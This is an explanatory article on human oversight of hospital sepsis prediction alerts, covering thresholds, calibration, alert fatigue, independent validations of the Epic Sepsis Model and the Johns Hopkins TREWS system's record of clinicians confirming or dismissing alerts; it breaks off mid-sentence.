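# Human oversight of sepsis prediction alerts: clinician override, confidence displays and what patients are told

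## How a sepsis alert works and where people check it

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. It can kill within days, and early on it looks like many other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore run software that uses the electronic record to estimate each patient's risk of having sepsis or soon developing it. When the estimated risk is high enough, the software sends a message, called a sepsis alert, to a nurse or doctor. The software does not start treatment itself, so a clinician has to decide whether the alert is right, and that decision is the main safeguard against acting on a wrong prediction. How well this safeguard works depends largely on how often earlier alerts were right and on what the clinician can find out about the current one.

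### Sepsis, and the harm of treating it late or wrongly

Roughly 49 million cases of sepsis and 13 million deaths from it occur each year, according to the international treatment guidelines, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). Many survivors have lasting physical, cognitive or mental health problems. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, the circulation also fails.

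Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and with intravenous fluids to keep blood flowing to the organs, and add drugs that raise blood pressure if fluids are not enough. The guidelines recommend antibiotics ideally within an hour if the patient is in shock or probably has sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, they suggest a rapid investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock, they suggest withholding antibiotics and watching the patient closely.

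People often justify alerts with estimates of how much delay raises mortality, but the evidence is weaker than readers might assume from those figures. MDedge's *Prediction models in sepsis*, a commentary for critical care doctors, gives a 4% to 9% rise for every hour. Prescott and colleagues rated the certainty behind their own timing advice as very low, because most of the evidence comes from observational studies, in which patients treated early may differ from those treated late in unmeasured ways. Two randomised trials found no link between earlier antibiotics and survival, though they mostly enrolled patients without shock, and the gap in timing between their groups was well under three hours. The link is strongest for septic shock and less certain for stable patients who might have sepsis, the group early-warning systems are meant to find.

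No single test is enough to diagnose sepsis. Laboratories identify a responsible microbe in about 60–70% of patients with sepsis, and blood cultures are positive in only 10–20%. Clinicians must combine the patient's history, the examination and the test results. Diagnosis is hardest when infection is unconfirmed and something else could explain the failing organs. The guidelines therefore grade sepsis as definite, probable, possible or unlikely.

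Assuming sepsis every time would lead to unnecessary treatment. Prescott and colleagues estimate that 10–30% of patients whom doctors first treat for sepsis turn out to have no bacterial infection. Antibiotics expose these patients to side effects and damage their normal gut bacteria, and every unnecessary course encourages resistant strains. The standard first dose of fluid is at least 30 millilitres per kilogram, or 2.1 litres for someone weighing 70 kg. Harm from fluid generally appears above about 50 millilitres per kilogram, but overload is more dangerous in hospitals with little equipment to support breathing. The guidelines recommend that doctors keep reassessing the patient as the fluid goes in.

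### From the record to the bedside

An alert starts with data that staff collect for other reasons, such as heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results. Models differ widely in how much data they use. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (Bignami, Berdini and colleagues, 2025) reviews one that needs only six vital signs and another that uses 168 hourly inputs. The model, which its developers have fitted to the records of past patients, calculates a risk score from these data. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a record system that many US hospitals use, recalculates its score every 15 minutes on a scale from 0 to 100 (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

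A score becomes an alert only when it crosses a threshold. Setting that threshold is the earliest point at which people exercise judgement, before any particular patient is involved. Epic suggested 25 as a starting value for evaluating its model, but each health system picks its own after testing on local patients. A hospital can run this test in "silent" mode, in which the model produces scores that the clinical teams never see.

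The hospital also decides what form the alert takes and who gets it. An interruptive alert breaks into the clinician's on-screen work, while a passive display shows a flag or score that staff need not answer. Some hospitals send alerts straight to the treating doctor. Others have a nurse review them first and call the doctor only about patients who look unwell or whose records support the suspicion. Based on low-certainty evidence, Prescott and colleagues suggest a "code sepsis" protocol, in which a positive screen brings a team to the bedside. This may be a dedicated team or the nurse, doctor and pharmacist already looking after the patient.

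At the bedside, a clinician examines the patient, looks for other explanations and may order more tests. The clinician can then confirm the alert or override it by recording that it is wrong or needs no action. Some systems, such as TREWS at Johns Hopkins, explicitly prompt the clinician to record this decision. Without such a prompt, the hospital cannot easily distinguish an alert that a clinician considered and rejected from one that nobody read. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) treats confirmation within three hours, and the start of treatment after it, as the signs that such a system works.

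Overriding an alert can also affect later ones, because many hospitals let staff mute further alerts on a patient for some hours. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an automatic eight-hour mute after each alert from the Epic model. With the mute, the model's ability to tell septic from non-septic patients fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a premature alert, and the mute then blocks the alerts that would have come at the right time.

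Confirming sepsis and ordering treatment are separate decisions. A doctor may agree that a patient has sepsis but give less fluid because the patient has a weak heart, or dismiss the sepsis alert but start antibiotics for a simple pneumonia. Staff can also review the system itself weeks or months later. They compare alerts with what happened to the patients, and can change the alert threshold, refit the model or switch it off. It helps if clinicians have recorded their overrides, especially with a reason, because otherwise reviewers see only that no treatment followed.

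### What an alert is worth

If 20 of 1,000 hospital patients have sepsis, a system with a sensitivity of 80% flags 80% of those 20, which is 16 patients. If its specificity is 90%, it leaves 90% of the 980 patients without sepsis unflagged and flags the other 10%, which is 98 patients. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, is therefore 16 out of 114, or 14%.

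Six in seven alerts are therefore false, even though the system sounds accurate. This is mostly because sepsis is rare. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same system would flag 80 of them along with 90 others, and the positive predictive value would be 47%. Still, a flagged patient's chance of sepsis is 14%, seven times the 2% chance before the alert, while only four of the 886 unflagged patients have sepsis. An alert is therefore a good reason to examine the patient, but not to start antibiotics without doing so.

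Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases, and lowering it does the opposite. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same model.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Septic patients flagged | Septic patients missed | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 60% | 96% | 12 | 8 | 39 | 24% |
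| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Lower | 95% | 75% | 19 | 1 | 245 | 7% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the lower one finds three more septic patients and adds 147 false alerts, or 49 for each extra patient found. Moving from the higher threshold to the middle one adds about 15 false alerts for each extra patient found. The model can't determine whether either change is worthwhile, because that depends on how many bedside assessments the staff can manage.

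Published models fall throughout this range. Bignami and colleagues review one with a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 98%, and another with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 64%. Among the same 1,000 patients, the first would catch about five of the 20 sepsis cases and raise about 20 false alerts, while the second would catch 18 and raise about 353.

The worked example is close to what hospitals see. Tuttle and colleagues ran the second Epic model silently over 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, with sepsis in 3.3% of them. At a threshold of 25, it had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. These figures count each stay once, however often the score crossed the threshold. When the researchers instead judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or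 24 false alerts for every true one. The 4% figure is probably closer to what clinicians experience, since alerts arrive one at a time. Performance at that threshold also varied widely by age. The model flagged 35% of septic patients under 34 and 67% of those over 69, but it also flagged about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis.

### Three things people call "confidence"

If the screen shows 30% beside a patient's name, that number is a risk score, an estimate of how likely the patient is to have sepsis. It is not a measure of the computer's confidence, and how far anyone should rely on it is a separate question.

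One part is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it scores at 30% have sepsis. Calibration describes a model's performance across many patients, so a hospital can check it only by comparing past scores with outcomes. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a breast cancer model. Among women it gave a 20% risk of recurrence, the true rate in new data was probably between 25% and 45%. A model can rank patients in the right order and still be miscalibrated. Some scores, such as the Epic model's, are not probabilities, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis.

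The other part is uncertainty about the score for this one patient. If the developers had drawn a different sample of past patients, the model and its scores would have been slightly different, and for some patients the score would have changed a lot. Riley and colleagues showed this by building a model of death after a heart attack twice, once with data from 40,830 patients and once with data from 500. The small-sample model gave one patient a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. Intervals tend to be widest for people with unusual combinations of characteristics, because the data include few patients like them. A confidence display, in the strict sense, gives the clinician this kind of information. Some systems go further and give no prediction for a patient unlike those in their training data.

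A wide interval around a risk estimate does not always affect the treatment decision. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider once the ten-year risk of heart disease reaches 10%. An interval from 30% to 95% doesn't change that decision, but one from 5% to 30% leaves it uncertain because it spans the threshold. The same reasoning applies to a sepsis threshold. However, a badly calibrated model can produce a narrow interval around the wrong risk. Even when a score is well calibrated and precise, a clinician who sees a 30% risk still doesn't know whether this patient is one of the 30 in 100 who will develop sepsis.

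### Ignoring alerts and trusting them too much

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts after many false or useless ones. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about hospital alerts in general, many of them about medicines. Some doctors had stopped noticing passive flags. Others recognised an alert from its title or colours and closed it without reading the rest. But several said that an alert they closed at once could still be a useful prompt, so a fast override doesn't prove fatigue. Sepsis alerts seem to be among the worse kinds. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital clinicians often cited them as unhelpful and rarely found them accurate or informative.

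Automation bias, the opposite failure, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The clearest measurement comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers got 79.7% of the mammograms right when the rating was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and the task was not sepsis, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a ward, where doctors know that most alerts are false.

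Clinicians can also over-rely on a system by failing to act when it gives no warning. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes this from following a wrong recommendation. In the worked example, the system never flagged four septic patients. There is no alert to override in these cases, so the patients depend on a nurse or doctor who still suspects sepsis without one.

In the United States, a federal quality measure called SEP-1 puts pressure on clinicians to treat. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main public health insurance programmes, introduced it in 2015. It measures whether staff completed set steps within three and six hours of recognising severe sepsis, including lactate tests, blood cultures, antibiotics and, for the sickest patients, fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. A hospital gets no credit for a case if staff miss any required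 step, as the physician Chanu Rhee explained in Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023). Hospitals' results have been public since 2018, and from fiscal year 2026 a hospital can also lose federal money for a poor result, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *SEP-1 does not affect mortality, study suggests*.

Doctors have an incentive to treat when an alert is doubtful, because a missed step counts against the hospital if the patient turns out to have sepsis, while antibiotics for a patient who turns out to have heart failure do not. The evidence that complying with the measure saves lives is weak. Becker's Hospital Review reports that University of California San Diego researchers found only limited support for an effect on mortality in an analysis of 17 observational studies. A 2025 study described in Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection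 Control found no association between compliance and lower mortality after adjusting for the complexity of the patients. The patients whose care failed the measure were more often older, had more other illnesses and more often arrived without a fever, which makes sepsis harder to recognise.

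## The Epic Sepsis Model: alerts that staff had little reason to trust

Epic Systems makes the medical record software that serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, and includes its sepsis model in that software. By 2021, 170 Epic customers with hundreds of hospitals were using the model, Fierce Healthcare reported. Independent tests of the first version gave much worse results than Epic's own tests. Much of that version's apparent accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to test for sepsis or treat it. Epic's second version does better, but most of its alerts are still false.

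### What the model calculates and what staff see

The first version of the model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, with the same weights at every hospital. In Siwicki's interview *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, said the model uses about 50 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, past hospital visits and medication orders. The software updates the score, which ranges from 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes.

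Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, an operations committee chose 6. These thresholds aren't comparable with the second version's starting value of 25, because the two models produce different scores.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes two public hospitals in Houston where staff got an interruptive alert when they opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6. The model gives each patient a single score, with no interval or other indication of how reliable it is.

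Epic denies that the model is secret, and told Fierce Healthcare that administrators can see the full formula and the inputs on their own systems. That helps a hospital test the model, but a nurse can't use a regression formula to tell whether a particular alert is false. Staff had to judge a new alert by examining the patient and remembering how earlier alerts had turned out.

### The 2021 validation at Michigan

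Researchers at the University of Michigan, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published what they described as the first independent validation of the model in 2021. They reviewed about 38,500 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with which patients developed sepsis. They excluded stays when staff could have received the alert, so it had not influenced the care they studied.

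Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations. It did not flag two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (sensitivity 33%), and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged never developed sepsis (positive predictive value 12%). If staff reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation.

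For a system meant to back up human judgement, the most important number is how many septic patients it finds whom clinicians have missed. The researchers counted patients as missed if they did not get timely antibiotics, which is an imperfect measure because a doctor can suspect sepsis and still be slow to treat it. The model flagged 183 such patients, or 7% of all septic patients, though people sometimes misread this as 7% of the missed ones. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 septic patients whom the model failed to flag got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves roughly 680 whom both the model and the clinicians missed. The model therefore caught about a fifth of the septic patients whom clinicians had missed. To do so, it flagged about 7,000 hospitalisations, or 38 for each of the 183 patients.

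The researchers also reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents, while the Michigan team found 0.63.

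In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis and could not learn from the cases they overlooked.

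The model's performance also varied across nine hospitals. It was worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This suggests that the model worked less well in hospitals with sicker patients, which have the most use for a warning system.

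### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

If the model had learned to recognise what doctors do when they suspect sepsis, it should be less accurate before they act. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The study used the highest score from each stay before a cut-off, then repeated the test with earlier cut-offs. The earliest and strictest cut-off was the first sign that a clinician was acting on possible sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

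| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | not given | 5.9% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Many accounts of the study misreport the first three AUROCs as percentages of patients. The University of Michigan's press release stated that the software could "correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time", and Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, repeats the mistake. The model's sensitivity, the percentage of patients with sepsis it correctly flagged, was 79% at best and 20% in the strictest test.

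In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a clinician had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Antibiotic orders came a median of 55 minutes before that point. The cut-off therefore matters a lot, because a test that counts every score up to the formal onset credits the model for many patients whom a clinician was already treating.

Part of the fall occurs because any model has less information to work with early in a stay. To separate this effect from any reliance on clinicians' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On that comparison, perhaps 60% of the drop in Epic's model reflects the difficulty of predicting early. The rest fits the suspicion that the model was relying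 on clinicians' orders. Leaving those orders out would not have been enough to fix it, since the simple model was also close to chance.

A model that alerts only when clinicians already suspect sepsis can look accurate and still be useless as a check on them. Suppose doctors order blood cultures for 100 of 1,000 patients, and sepsis is present in 20 of those 100 and five of the other 900. Software that raised an alert after every culture order, and at no other time, would have a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 20%, both well above what Epic's model achieved in the 2021 validation. But the doctor who ordered the culture already had reason to think the patient had about a one in five chance of sepsis, so the alert would add no information. The software would also miss all five patients whom nobody suspected.

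An alert that only reflects the doctor's own opinion could even do harm, because an unsure doctor may mistake it for a second opinion and become more confident. The hospital's records are misleading in the same way. They show the doctor and the model in agreement, which looks like confirmation, although neither judgment was an independent check on the other.

Ostermayer and colleagues studied the model in live use across 145,885 emergency visits to the Houston hospitals in 2023. Among septic patients who had an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. When the researchers counted only sepsis that began within six hours after the alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Even these figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers' definition of sepsis required a blood culture and antibiotics,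 which the alert itself may have prompted staff to order.

### How staff responded

There is less evidence on what staff did with the alerts. Mirugwe writes, in the essay already mentioned, that staff at a major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, but cites a 2024 paper comparing early warning scores rather than the health system's own count. Without that count, readers cannot tell which alerts the figure covers or what "acknowledged" meant, so it is not reliable evidence.

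*Alert to Action* (2023) describes a pilot at Ochsner Health, a Louisiana hospital group that uses the Epic model. Ochsner redesigned its sepsis alerts and added a shared checklist so that the whole team could see what had been decided. Staff acted on 16.46% of the redesigned alerts, compared with 8.4% to 12.1% for all alerts of this kind at Ochsner. Because the comparison group includes alerts about every sort of problem, the difference doesn't show how much the redesign contributed.

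A response rate of 16% is not enough to tell whether staff were neglecting the alerts. If one alert in eight is right, staff who act on one in six could be picking out the right ones, but they could equally be closing true and false alerts at random.

Staff can also object to the system as a whole, as nurses at Michigan did when they reported too many sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later reported that, across four health systems, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining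 patients were sicker on average, and the alerts may have been no less accurate than before. But nurses still had more alerts to handle, under procedures designed for bacterial sepsis.

### Epic's reply and the MetroHealth trial

Epic responded to the 2021 validation mainly by arguing that the threshold was wrong for the purpose. It said a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while doctors and nurses on the ward need a higher threshold that produces fewer false alarms. It also said each hospital must tune the model before using it. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, quotes a company statement that described the 183 patients as people who "otherwise might have been missed".

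The points about the 183 patients and about thresholds in general are fair, but the threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended. The model missed two-thirds of the septic patients at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. Changing the threshold also cannot raise the AUROC, which was the figure furthest from Epic's own.

Epic also compares the model with the cruder methods that hospitals used before. Barey told Siwicki that the model found about 10% more septic patients than a standard checklist of inflammation signs and raised alerts on 27% fewer patients. At UCHealth in Colorado, she said, it produced 19% fewer alerts than the Modified Early Warning Score, a points system based mainly on vital signs. Switching from one of those methods to Epic's model may well spare nurses some interruptions. But the UCHealth figure measures only the number of alerts, not how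 many of the remaining ones were correct.

The strongest evidence for Epic's model is a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland that serves many patients with little money or insurance. Between August and December 2019, MetroHealth randomly assigned emergency patients to have their alerts shown or hidden. ContagionLive reports that the 285 patients whose alerts were shown received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the 313 whose alerts were hidden. The patients whose alerts were shown also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. Barey described the gain as almost an hour, but the medians differ by 42 minutes. She also said MetroHealth ended the trial early because the alerts were working well. Trials that stop early for success tend to overstate the benefit.

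Although the model gave so little advance warning, its alerts at MetroHealth may have helped speed up treatment because they went to pharmacists as well as physicians, so a second person knew that a patient might need antibiotics soon (Medical Xpress, 2021). Singh, of the Michigan team, suggested in Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions* that many of the patients had already been recognised as septic. He still thought the result important, because a modest model tied to a definite response can save time in a department where antibiotics usually take three hours. An alert can speed up treatment that a doctor is already considering without adding anything to the diagnosis. The trial is good evidence for that use, but offers little evidence on whether the model finds patients whom doctors would have missed. The result also may not carry over to other hospitals. Kamran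 and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

Evidence that the model saves lives is weaker. In an application for an industry award, Ochsner Health (2024) reported that its risk-adjusted sepsis mortality fell by nearly 20% between 2022 and 2023, and counted 112 lives saved. It credited the Epic model and nurses who supported the wards remotely, but it had no comparison group, and the figures can't separate the two contributions. Another before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after the alert was introduced. However, it identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care stays the same.

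### The second version and local retraining

Epic released a second version in 2022, which replaces the single formula with a large set of decision trees. Each hospital system trains the model on its own past patients. The new version also uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires signs of organ damage in a patient with suspected infection. The inputs still include medicines that patients have received, so the earlier concern that the model echoes doctors' decisions still has to be tested.

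An early evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi (2025) found an AUROC of 0.90 for the new version in an emergency department, compared with 0.77 for the old one. The largest comparison so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems. All four had switched their live alerts to the new version and kept the old one running silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. The table gives the results with each site's threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients. "Recognition" means the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

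| Health system | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before recognition | Median warning before recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

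The main improvement is the small drop from the fourth column to the fifth. The new version can still rank patients by risk before clinicians have acted, which the old one could not do at Michigan in 2024. When it correctly flags a patient, it typically does so hours before the first order. A hospital can't borrow another's settings, because the score threshold that caught 60% of septic patients was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

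False alerts remain the main burden. Even at the best of the four sites, about three in four flagged patients did not develop sepsis. If staff respond to each alert separately and look for sepsis within 12 hours, they must handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, so staff had no usable prediction for patients who became septic in that hour without one. The researchers had to exclude these patients, who made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan.

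Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. The AUROC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits and stays. Easy cases raised that figure a good deal, because 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department and very few of those who did had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up three-quarters of the septic cases and are the patients doctors are most likely to need help with.

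At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of all visits and stays, and 11.4% of those flagged had sepsis. This share, the positive predictive value, did not exceed 50% at any threshold. Earlier work cited by Kamran and colleagues suggested that alerts might be worth the interruption at 60%.

On echoing, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in accuracy when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. With only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC fell to 0.75. This result deserves some weight because lactate was the most common first order in the 2024 Michigan study. But it is hard to interpret, because another measure of accuracy, which depends on how common sepsis is in the sample, rose. That suggests the restriction had changed the mix of patients. The four-system study found almost no drop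 when only scores from before lactate orders were used.

Both studies count a patient as septic only if clinicians eventually order a culture and give antibiotics. If the model flags a septic patient whom nobody treats for infection, the study records a false alarm. The data can therefore show that the new version warns earlier than clinicians act, but not how often it catches a case they would have missed altogether.

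In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version of the model for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

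## The Johns Hopkins system that asks doctors to confirm or dismiss

Hospitals using the Epic model mostly recorded whether treatment followed an alert, not what the clinician thought of it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built a sepsis system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), that asks for the clinician's opinion and records it. Over two years at five hospitals, doctors evaluated more than 28,000 of its alerts, enough to measure how accurate their evaluations were. A doctor's confirmation roughly doubled the chance that a flagged patient had sepsis. But when patients did have sepsis, doctors dismissed about three in ten of the alerts they evaluated.

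### What the doctor sees

TREWS signals an alert with an icon in the clinician's patient list. As Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, the designers chose this passive display to limit interruptions and alert fatigue. A nurse can look at the alert first and pass it to a doctor if the patient shows signs of a new or worsening infection or seems confused. The final verdict belongs to a doctor or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner. ("Doctor" here covers both.)

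Clicking the icon opens a page in the patient's chart that lists the measurements the model used, with a star beside the most important ones. The page also gives estimated probabilities of sepsis and of death, and shows which sepsis treatment steps staff have already taken.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software assigned the stars. The software replaced each of the patient's values in turn with the average for all patients and recalculated the risk. If replacing the patient's lactate with the average changed the risk a lot, for example, lactate got a star. A star therefore marks a value that had a large effect on the risk score, and that value may or may not be a sign of infection.

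The page, as the researchers describe it, does not show the doctor how reliable the score is for the individual patient. The developers built in a method for suppressing alerts they considered untrustworthy, but it runs before any alert reaches the doctor.

The page then prompts the doctor to say whether the patient has sepsis now. The doctor can confirm the alert, dismiss it, or pause it until more information is available, so a doctor waiting for a laboratory result doesn't have to record a guess. Doctors can also ignore the question, or order treatment in another part of the same page without answering it.

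TREWS replaced a much cruder alert at the first hospital to use it. The older alert opened a pop-up window whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. One doctor called it "irritating" because it prompted staff to reorder a lactate test each time they opened the chart, even after they had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

### Waiting for signs that a doctor can check

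A model that learns from past patients can raise its estimate of risk before any single sign of sepsis is obvious. But at the first hospital, the developers delayed TREWS alerts until there was an indicator of organ dysfunction, after early feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team.

Doctors decide to treat sepsis on the basis of specific signs. A doctor who gets an alert hours before those signs appear will examine the patient, find little, and probably dismiss the alert. If the patient develops sepsis the next day, the alert was correct, but the doctor may remember it as a false alarm and trust the next one less. Delaying the alert until signs appear shortens the warning somewhat but gives the doctor evidence to check.

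Henry, Kornfield and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms were apparent. Some wanted evidence from clinical trials. Others said they would need to see for themselves cases where a doctor dismissed an alert and the patient later turned out to have sepsis. A hospital that records dismissals could collect such cases and show them to its doctors.

The developers used the same model at all five hospitals but set a separate threshold for each. They ran the model on each hospital's past records and chose the threshold that would have caught 80% of its septic patients. This avoids the problem with the Epic model, where the same score can mean very different things in different places. However, the false alarm rate can still vary between hospitals, because only the sensitivity is fixed. Before switching the alerts on, the team ran them silently to check how many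 each part of the hospital would get, and then tried them with a small group of users.

### How often doctors answered

Henry and colleagues studied TREWS between April 2018 and March 2020, with hospitals joining at different times. It screened 469,419 emergency visits and hospital stays and flagged 31,591 of them, about 13 a day for each hospital. Doctors entered an evaluation for 89% of the flagged patients, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated.

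An 89% response rate is unusually high. Earlier studies of alerts typically reported response rates of 6% to 45%, or relied on dedicated staff to review the alerts. The passive icon was probably not the only reason, because the Johns Hopkins team also trained staff, recruited supporters among the clinicians, answered questions through a feedback button and reviewed weekly emails on how each unit was using the alerts. A hospital that buys the software without this support may get fewer responses.

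Henry and colleagues also credit the system's accuracy, but their comparison exaggerates its lead. They compare the share of evaluated alerts that doctors confirmed, about one in three, with a figure of 2.4% for the Epic model. The 2.4% is the share of individual alerts followed by sepsis within 24 hours, while the TREWS figure counts patients and relies on the doctor's opinion at the time. Later review of the records showed that 8,033 of the 31,591 patients flagged by TREWS had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 25%. The comparable figure for Epic's first version at Michigan was 12%. TREWS flagged 82% of septic patients and Epic's model flagged 33%, although the two studies covered different patients and defined sepsis differently.

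### The doctor's verdict as a second test

A doctor who confirms or dismisses an alert is in effect running a second diagnostic test on patients the software has already flagged. The doctor's accuracy can be measured in the same way as the software's, by checking each verdict against whether the patient had sepsis. The breakdown below comes from the preprint that Henry and colleagues posted in July 2021. *Nature Medicine* published the final version a year later with the same main figures: 9,805 septic patients, 82% of them flagged, 89% of alerts evaluated and 38% of those confirmed.

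| Evaluated alerts | Doctor confirmed | Doctor dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 5,388 | 2,215 | 7,603 |
| Patient did not have sepsis | 5,256 | 15,384 | 20,640 |
| Total | 10,644 | 17,599 | 28,243 |

Before the doctor confirmed or dismissed the alert, a patient in this group had a 27% chance of sepsis (7,603 out of 28,243). The chance rose to 51% if the doctor confirmed the alert (5,388 out of 10,644) and fell to 13% if the doctor dismissed it (2,215 out of 17,599). Of all the patients TREWS screened, 2.1% had sepsis, so patients with dismissed alerts were still six times as likely to have it as the average screened patient.

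Doctors confirmed 71% of the alerts for patients with sepsis and dismissed 75% of the alerts for patients without it. These figures are the sensitivity and specificity of the doctor's review as a second test. Dividing the 71% by the 25% of non-septic patients' alerts that doctors wrongly confirmed gives a likelihood ratio of 2.8. A confirmation therefore multiplies the odds of sepsis by 2.8, which is useful but far from proof. Doctors wrongly dismissed one alert for every seven they dismissed correctly.

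Two tests in a row find fewer patients than either would alone, because a patient has to pass both. The 9,805 septic patients divide as follows:
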